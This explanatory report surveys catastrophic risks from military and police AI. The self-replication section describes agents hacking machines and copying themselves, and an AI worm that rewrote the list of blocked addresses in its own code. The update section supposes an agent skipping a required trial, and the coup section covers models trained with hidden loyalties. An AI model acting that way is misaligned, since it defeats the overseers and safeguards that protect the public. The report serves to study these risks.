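None of these studies measured how a model's advice affects the people who read it. An experiment could give teams of officers the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and vary whether the model recommended restraint or a nuclear threat. If the teams' decisions followed the recommendation, an aggressive model would be dangerous even with a person in charge of every launch. If experienced officers mostly ignored bad advice, the results of the war games would be much less worrying.

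## How much damage could a runaway AI do?

A runaway AI could plausibly black out a region or disable millions of computers, and people would die as a result. The evidence for anything larger is much weaker. To kill millions, an AI would have to keep essential services down for weeks while people tried to restore them, or draw nuclear-armed states into a war. Nobody has shown that an AI could keep services down that long by itself, and a war would depend on how people reacted.

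### Weapons run out of fuel

In October 2007 an automatic anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. It fired on the crews of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14, and stopped when it ran out of ammunition. Accounts differ on whether software or a mechanical part was at fault.

An armed vehicle that turned on its own side would face similar limits. A tank carries about 40 shells for its main gun and needs refuelling within a day of hard driving, and a small attack drone usually flies for less than an hour. Both need people to bring supplies and replace worn parts. For this reason, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) compares a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident.

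The comparison is weaker for a whole fleet, because one faulty or malicious software update could reach every drone of the same type. If it reached 100,000 armed drones and each killed one person, the death toll would match those of the worst earthquakes of this century but remain well below millions. The real toll would probably be much lower, because most stockpiled drones are stored in crates without a charged battery or a warhead, and soldiers have to prepare each one.

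Automation could remove that protection. If depots, lorries and assembly lines all ran without staff, people could no longer cut off a rogue fleet's supplies by refusing to work. But an AI that controlled only the final assembly line would run out of parts, because a drone's motors, batteries and chips come from many suppliers, often in several countries.

A runaway AI might get people to help it. A driver who receives an order for fuel can't easily tell whether an officer or an AI sent it, and an AI with stolen money could pay contractors who never learned what their work was for. Such deception seems most useful before an attack. Once drones had started killing people, drivers would have a strong reason to check who was giving the orders.

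### The argument about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar think software is a more credible route to catastrophe than rogue vehicles. They worry about military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that a state had deployed one, but they argued that AI tools could already do most of the separate jobs involved, and that the main thing missing was a reliable way to run those tools together towards a goal.

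States have reasons to build such agents. Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water puts pressure on its government, and computer attacks are cheap and easy to deny. A small country without nuclear weapons could also set up an agent to retaliate if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet, much as the Soviet Union intended with Perimeter. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push governments into deploying these agents before testing them properly.

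This means the argument depends less on speculation about an AI's goals. An escaped AI office assistant would need a reason to attack a power station, but a military agent might already have orders to do so. To go wrong, it would only have to attack the wrong country or continue after a ceasefire.

An agent could also copy itself onto computers around the world. Engineers who shut down one copy would still have to find the others, and might never be sure they had found them all. Many utilities lack manual controls and properly separated networks, because these cost money and managers trust their existing defences.

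Dubber and Lazar use a lower threshold for "catastrophic" than millions of deaths. They adopt the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, which covers unlikely events with enormous losses. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is at the lower end of his scale.

They consider three objections:

- **Fragility.** Autonomous agents may break down when they meet something unexpected. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, which makes them easier to deal with than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that spread by themselves in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.
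- **Size and detection.** A capable AI model is a very large file, so defenders might notice it moving. Dubber and Lazar point to thieves who took hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed.
- **A ban.** States could agree not to build such agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that anyone could verify this, and they note that hacking tools leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the US National Security Agency's tools, which other attackers then used.

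The reply about fragility shows that a program can do great damage without being clever, but it doesn't show that a complicated agent would keep working for months. WannaCry also had a weakness that its makers presumably didn't intend. Before running, it checked whether a certain web address existed, and a British researcher halted most of its spread by registering that address.

Their answer on detection is more convincing for an agent that hides than for one that attacks. A thief tries to go unnoticed, but an agent that shuts down a water plant alerts everyone the plant supplies. The agent could keep some copies hidden while others attacked, but each attack would give investigators new evidence of how the agent worked. Surviving somewhere on the internet is also much easier than keeping a city's power off.

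### Can an AI copy itself?

An AI can break into other computers and copy itself onto them under favourable laboratory conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. Given a single instruction, one small model whose files anyone can download copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the last copy was still able to continue.

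The study's best-known result, a rise in success from 6 to 81 per cent in under a year, comes from three versions of Claude. Claude had no access to its own files, so it installed a copy of Qwen, an open Chinese model, instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Took full control of the target | Set up a working copy of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 6% |
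| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 81% |

Even the oldest of these models could break into the target every time. Later models improved at the routine work of moving huge files and getting the software to run. That fits the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

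Copies spread by the same arithmetic as a disease. If each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies grows when n × p is above one. Each copy would therefore need at least 17 attempts at a 6 per cent success rate, or two at 81 per cent. Palisade also built a simulator with unlimited targets, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

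Palisade calls that figure an upper limit, and the real number would almost certainly be far lower. The researchers built the targets with easy flaws and no other defences, and they told the agents which machine to attack. Each target also had the expensive graphics chips that a large model needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such chips would be the main obstacle. They also note that no model in AISI's tests had tried to copy itself spontaneously, so Palisade's results show what an agent can do when asked to.

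A second experiment relaxed some of these conditions. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released an AI worm, a program that spreads by itself, into an isolated network of 33 machines. *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines across 15 seven-day trials. Only the more powerful machines ran the AI model, and the weaker ones sent queries to it. Most individual attempts failed, but the worm kept making more.

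The worm also found a list of blocked addresses in its own code and rewrote the list without being told to. Engineers who want to contain an agent should therefore keep the restrictions where the agent can't edit them.

Every machine in that network had known weaknesses. Trevor Horwitz, a corporate security chief quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, said real company networks are messier, with odd settings, old systems and security tools that would slow a worm down. He expects attackers to start by using AI for parts of an attack.

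That matches what investigators have found so far. Charl van der Walt, head of research at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, counted about 7,500 cyber-extortion incidents in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Not all of them involved AI, and an AI did not run the whole attack in any of those his team analysed, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*. The attackers were mostly criminals, however, and a state's agents might be better hidden.

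The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacks on water and power systems in about nine out of ten attempts. Frenos, which sells protection against such attacks, acknowledged that the models sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (2026) also describes a real attack on a Mexican water utility that January. The attackers used Claude to identify the system's monitoring screens but failed to reach the controls.

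AI helps defenders too. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 software flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *Patching in the AI age*, in The Straits Times, reported that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI is more valuable to defenders than to attackers. She may be right about large companies with staff who can install the fixes. But a water company with 20-year-old pumps may have no fix to install, or may be unable to stop the pumps to install one.

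### How one fault reaches millions of machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to computers running Windows. The update made CrowdStrike's program check 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing piece from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

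In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers, with no AI or attacker involved. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, but they included many at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

The fault spread so far because the same program ran on all these machines, had deep access to each one and accepted updates automatically. CrowdStrike also sent the update to everyone at once instead of testing it on a few customers first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed.

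Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. But many people could work at once, and about 99 per cent of the machines were running again within ten days. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

Something similar may have happened in November 2026, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all had outages. Microsoft's lasted more than 24 hours. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to fix flaws that AI had discovered, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, but the evidence supports this explanation only for the NSA's outage. *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that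 an official tied that outage to a fix for a flaw found with heavy AI assistance, while Microsoft and JPMorgan gave other causes and the regulator had not identified an underlying one.

AI agents could make this kind of failure more common. Suppose a group of hospitals lets an agent install updates on all its computers. The agent has a deadline, but the rules require it to try each update on a few machines for a day first. If it treats the trial as an obstacle, as the agents in OpenAI's tests treated other restrictions, it might skip the trial and install a faulty update everywhere at once. It wouldn't need to escape or copy itself, because the hospitals would already have given it access to every machine.

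*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they depend on the same AI models. For example, two hospitals that buy software from different companies could still be exposed to the same flaw if both companies checked their code with the same model and it missed the flaw.

Recovering from a runaway AI agent would be much harder than recovering from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, because the agent could resist attempts to remove it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, and they wanted backup systems and a plan prepared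 beforehand. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so the exercise is evidence that the government was unprepared, not that such an attack is likely.

The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. This may be the most dangerous part of the scenario, because if officials blamed China for an attack by an AI that nobody controlled, their retaliation could do more damage than the AI.

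Some ways of stopping a runaway AI could also be destructive. Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the exercise, has examined three ways to stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs to hunt it. A pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's computers would destroy other electronics too, and an internet shutdown would stop many of the services people were trying to save.

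### A region, the world or everyone

Hackers have already caused regional damage without AI. In December 2015, they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, until engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. An AI could plausibly do the same or worse, even by accident. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, said that a state that had broken into food or water systems might cause an outage by losing control of its own AI agent.

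GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout of about 100 million people for a week, or 700 million person-days without power. The Ukrainian attack caused at most 56,000 customer-days without power, so even allowing for several people per customer, the gap is several thousandfold. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to overcome. The harder part is carrying out such a large operation, and AI agents that can work in parallel for days may make that easier.

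Even that blackout would probably not kill millions. When a winter storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes in Texas in February 2021, some of them for days, the state counted 246 deaths. At the same death rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would kill roughly 2,000. A week without power would be deadlier, especially if water and fuel ran out, but other regions could send generators, food and engineers. To cause a global catastrophe, the failures would have to last much longer or hit so many places that nobody could send help. This is possible in principle, but the experiments with self-copying AI are far from demonstrating it.

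Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so an argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, not just why a disaster would be terrible. In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND investigated whether an AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for one that would disprove it. Vermeer, the scientist, summarised the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

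They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
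- **Changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to persuade people to help and keep its secret, and the ability to continue after society had collapsed. They judged extinction very hard but not impossible to cause, and thought that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposed halting AI development on these grounds, but supported safety research and measures that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving monitoring for pandemics.

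The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, disputed RAND's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligent AI might find a route to extinction that RAND had not considered. It also argued that an AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and cause extinction later. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered.

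The objection about unknown routes is hard to answer because no list could be complete, but for the same reason it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is. The Rotterdam argument is stronger, and it exposes a limit of the RAND study, which examined whether an AI could kill everyone and not whether it could rule them. But Germany did not defeat the Netherlands by bombing alone. Its troops had already overrun much of the country, and it had soldiers and officials to occupy it afterwards. To do the work of those soldiers and officials, an AI would need either machines that people could not cut off from fuel and parts or a large number of people willing to obey it.

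## What are the dangers when police rely on AI?

Officers already arrest innocent people because software suggested the wrong name. A larger danger is that a ruler could one day use machines to do what human officers would refuse to do. Those machines would be the occupying force that an AI or a dictator needs to hold a country. This is some way off, because police in 2026 use AI mostly to search, sort and write.

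### What police use

| Tool | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Finds faces that resemble a photo, or sends an alert when a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist | Whether to stop or arrest anyone |
| Drones sent to emergency calls | Fly much of the route by themselves and send back video | Whether to send the drone, and how to respond |
| Licence-plate networks | Read passing plates and compare them with lists of wanted cars | Whether to stop the car |
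| Risk software | Scores places or people by the chance of a crime | Where to patrol and whom to visit |
| Report-writing software | Drafts a report from body-camera sound | What to correct before signing |
| Ground robots | Keep their balance and climb stairs | Where the robot goes, and any use of force |

No police agency has publicly said that it lets software decide to use force. But an alert can have nearly the same effect if officers act on it without checking. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a family with four children at gunpoint in a car park after a plate reader linked their car to a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number.

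American police have used a robot to kill. On 7 July 2016 a gunman shot dead five officers in Dallas, then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. The robot was not autonomous, since people chose the target, steered the robot and triggered the explosion.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill when lives were at risk and other options had failed. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and banned the practice for the time being. The police had 17 robots, none of them armed, and nobody had proposed letting software choose a target.

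### Two real systems called Skynet

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran a program called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers, for example by swapping SIM cards in the same handset. Leaked documents show that it gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved meeting militants. A program that wrongly flagged just 0.008 per cent of people would flag 4,400 in a database of 55 million. SKYNET was linked to drone operations, but nobody has shown that a score alone led to a strike.

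China's Skynet is a network of police cameras named after an old saying that heaven's net is vast and lets nothing through. In 2017 the BBC reporter John Sudworth gave the police in Guiyang his photo to test the network, and officers stopped him seven minutes after he set out. By 2023 China had more than 700 million surveillance cameras of all kinds.

Both systems help people find other people. Neither is an autonomous AI with aims of its own or command of any weapons.

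### From a face match to a jail cell

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over thefts in a state she says she had never visited. Her case is still before the courts, but the main events are fairly clear:

1. In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota.
2. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a search engine for faces. It returned a picture of Lipps from social media as a possible lead.
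3. West Fargo's police did not seek a warrant, according to the lawsuit, but the lead reached detectives in Fargo. They "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the banks' surveillance photos, as their former chief admits in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.
4. The detective in charge compared the suspect with Lipps's social media and driving-licence photos, then obtained a warrant.
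5. On 14 July officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting, about 1,200 miles from Fargo.
6. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota. Unrelated probation violations accounted for part of that time, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.
7. Her lawyer asked for her bank records. They showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after the arrest. Lipps says she had lost her home and car by then.

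Even a perfect match could have led to the wrong woman, because the photo on a fake identity card doesn't have to show the person carrying it. Something similar happened to a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, Florida. A man trying to entice a child online had sent an undercover officer photos of the manager, taken from the internet. Face recognition correctly identified the manager, and police arrested him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) puts his family's losses at $45,000.

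Lipps's lawsuit alleges that the detective presented a lead as a positive identification. Fargo denies this and says its investigators also used other methods. The city acknowledged in its reply to the court that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. If the allegation is true, the case resembles the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship, in which an uncertain claim looked more certain after passing through another office.

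Police often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing a witness a line-up of photos, but this is a weaker check than it seems. The software picks someone because he looks like the culprit, and police then put his photo among those of people chosen for looking like him. A witness who remembers the culprit's face may well choose him even if he is innocent, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The match and the line-up can therefore both be wrong for the same reason, like two missile sensors that share a fault.

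The man in that lawsuit, Robert Dillon, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach where someone had tried to lure a child. The software gave his photo a similarity score of 93 per cent, and a restaurant employee picked him out of a line-up. Staff had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of plate-reader records found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. The police left both facts out of their application for a warrant, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. Automation bias may explain why the match carried so much weight, but the officers also ignored the plate-reader evidence, which came from another automated system.

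A police officer in Reno, Nevada, trusted a casino's facial recognition match over a man's photo identification and arrested him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected the man of conspiring with someone at the state's vehicle licensing agency. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

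By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 such wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, put the number at 16 or more in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because defendants who never learn of a search can't complain about it.

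In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongly arrested man's lawsuit against a detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that the judge refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.

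### How accurate is face recognition?

A similarity score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the police have the right person. Suppose officers search ten million photos with software that wrongly matches one stranger in a million. The search will return ten innocent people on average and at most one culprit, who may not be in the database. A larger database produces more false matches, and they look more like the culprit.

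Scanning a crowd for a short list of wanted people is an easier task. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. The police published an error rate of 0.0009 per cent, which is the share of all faces scanned. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nearly 4 per cent. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that police there may not arrest anyone on a live alert alone.

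Errors don't fall equally on everyone. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that British police were using to search their national database. The testers searched for people who were not in the database and, at one of the less strict settings, counted how often the software wrongly offered a match:

| Person in the photo | Searches that produced a false match |
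|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black women only | 9.9% |

The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing. The software and setting make a large difference. In 2023 the same laboratory tested the live cameras of London's Metropolitan Police and found no significant difference between groups at the strict setting the force uses. In the year to September 2025 those cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but they justify continued monitoring.

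### What do police gain?

The London cameras also helped officers make 962 arrests that year. If the ten false alerts led only to brief identity checks, many people would accept that trade-off. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the police might have found some of these suspects anyway.

Drones can save police time. Chula Vista, in California, began sending them to emergency calls in 2018. Its police say that a drone often arrives before a patrol car, and that in about a quarter of cases the video has shown that no car is needed. These are the department's own figures, with no comparison group. Drones can also make a call safer, for example by showing that a reported gun is a cigarette lighter. But they also film the gardens they cross on the way.

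Flock Safety, which runs the largest American network of licence-plate readers, says its technology helps to solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. This is the boldest claim about solved cases. It comes from the company's own study, and one of the academics who oversaw that study later expressed doubts about the data.

Tests of risk software have had mixed results. In a Los Angeles trial published in 2015, police patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. Patrols in the algorithm's areas reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, although several of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sold the algorithm. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the same company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime of the predicted kind. Both results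 could be right, because a patrol might prevent the crime that the software predicted, but such a low success rate gives officers little reason to trust a prediction.

Software that writes police reports seems to have saved less time than its makers promised. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers with the software did not finish reports any faster. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. An officer will catch that error, but a plausible one, such as a threat that nobody made, could end up as evidence in court.

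Police could keep most of the benefits of face recognition under a rule against acting on a match alone. Eurasia Review suggests setting aside the software's suggestion and asking what independent evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Lipps's case there seems to have been almost none. Her lawyer checked her bank records in far less time than she spent in jail.

### Surveillance and officers who can refuse

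Police use of AI could contribute to a catastrophe by helping a small group seize control of a country and keep it. Wrongful arrests are serious, but even thousands of them would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

Rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. On 5 October 2000 a huge crowd marched on the parliament in Belgrade because President Slobodan Milošević would not accept that he had lost an election. Most of the police ignored orders to stop the crowd by force, and Milošević conceded the next day.

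Surveillance has also depended on people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or roughly one for every 57 inhabitants. Software can now listen to calls, follow cars and recognise faces with far fewer people. This helps explain why Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

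China's Xinjiang region is the clearest example of how surveillance software can help a government detain people in large numbers. According to an official document leaked in 2019, a police data system there flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The software remained under human control and, as far as anyone knows, did not malfunction.

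Robots could replace most of those people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. The same question applies to police robots that clear crowds from a square.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, make the fullest case that AI could let a few people seize a state. They have in mind future systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They expect the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and describe three ways in which AI could help them:

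- Machines could be openly loyal to one person. A president might insist that police and military robots obey the head of state, as human forces are supposed to, without any duty to check whether an order is legal.
- Loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to appear neutral while it served that person, then use it to build later models with the same hidden loyalty.
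- A few people could have sole access to the best AI. They could use it to plan, to find gaps in the law or to hack their opponents' systems.

Open loyalty seems the most relevant to police. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes how a president might use it. The president begins to ignore courts and the legislature. When protesters gather, drones disperse them, probably without shooting many. Officials who resist are jailed or replaced by AI systems, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop the president. The plan needs no brilliant strategy and little secrecy, because the president can claim at each step that the machines are following lawful commands.

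Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. A minority can win this way if the other soldiers don't realize they outnumber it.

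For the same reason, a ruler would not need to control every machine. Suppose a capital has 10,000 police drones. The president secretly controls 1,000, and the manufacturer has programmed the other 9,000 to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The manufacturer's rule would leave the president's drones unopposed, even though it sounds neutral.

### Would it work?

Today's police robots could not carry out such a coup. San Francisco's police have only 17, and a drone can film a crowd but can't guard a prisoner or run a court. By comparison, the United States has more than 700,000 police officers with powers of arrest. Davidson and colleagues don't dispute this, since their argument is about machines that can fully replace soldiers and officers. The argument gives governments a reason to set rules before they buy such machines, but little information about the risk in 2026.

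A coup also needs cooperation from people far beyond the police. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where the military took power but became so unpopular that it eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Power stations, ports and hospitals need staff, who can strike. Davidson says advanced AI could replace these workers too. This is possible in principle, but automating much of an economy would be much harder than automating a riot squad, and a ruler who had automated only the riot squad might face the same problem as Ghana's generals.

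There are also technical obstacles. A real force would have hundreds of kinds of equipment running different software, and Davidson admits that making all of it secretly loyal might be too hard. An auditor could also discover a hidden loyalty years later in an old copy of the model. These obstacles apply much more to a company plotting in secret than to a president giving orders openly.

The danger also depends on the country. American soldiers are strongly committed to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in Russia or China, where the leader already controls most of the state. Automation there might prevent another uprising like Belgrade's rather than help overthrow a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns that a dictator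 with fully loyal robot police could suppress any uprising.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties and protect the training process from tampering by insiders. They also propose that governments should require official AI systems to follow the law even when someone orders them to break it, and buy the systems from several suppliers so that no one person controls enough machines to take power. A determined president could repeal some of these rules, but would have to do so in public, which would warn opponents.

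The hardest of these proposals is to build a machine that refuses illegal orders. Anthropic's published principles for Claude compare its refusal to help someone seize power illegitimately to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), those principles don't govern the models that Anthropic supplies to the US military. Many officials would object to a police drone that judged whether its orders were legal, because it might wrongly refuse a legal one. A drone that declined to act and reported the order to a court would be less worrying than one that fought its commander. But refusal alone might not stop a coup, as the example of the 9,000 idle drones shows.

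### Misuse or revolt?

In policing, human misuse is much more plausible than a machine revolt. Today's police software doesn't control weapons on its own, and most of it cannot plan, so a revolt would require several changes at once. People can misuse software that does what its owner wants, which is what developers are trying to build and police forces want to buy. Police in Xinjiang have already used such software to detain large numbers of people in camps.

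A ruler who automated the police would make a revolt by the machines more likely, though. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that such a ruler would have to trust the machines with little human supervision, because most people who could supervise them would oppose the coup.

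## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Grey and Segerie compiled a list of experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which range from less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The main surveys cover AI in general, and there appears to be no published estimate of the chance that AI in armed forces or policing causes a catastrophe.

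The nearest thing to a military estimate is a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The foreword, co-written by Shanahan, Project Maven's first head, says that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. That risk is of losing control of highly advanced AI, not of any particular military use. The result also doesn't show how high respondents think the risk is, since the majority would include both someone who estimates 1 per cent and accepts none and someone who estimates 30 per cent and accepts 10. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, supported the survey.

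An older survey gives a rough idea of how much of the worry is about war. In 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 75 researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among possible causes. The median share for war was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, as it was for each of the other four named scenarios. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

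Other work on military technology doesn't give a probability of catastrophe either. In *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies*, 30 experts scored how twelve technologies might affect international stability by 2040, but these scores aren't probabilities. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) notes that states also lack a shared framework for assessing the dangers of military AI.

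### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The most widely quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. That was 15 per cent of the people contacted. Some respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each answering one of three versions of the question.

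| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to this outcome. Different people answered each version, but the 2022 survey produced the same medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

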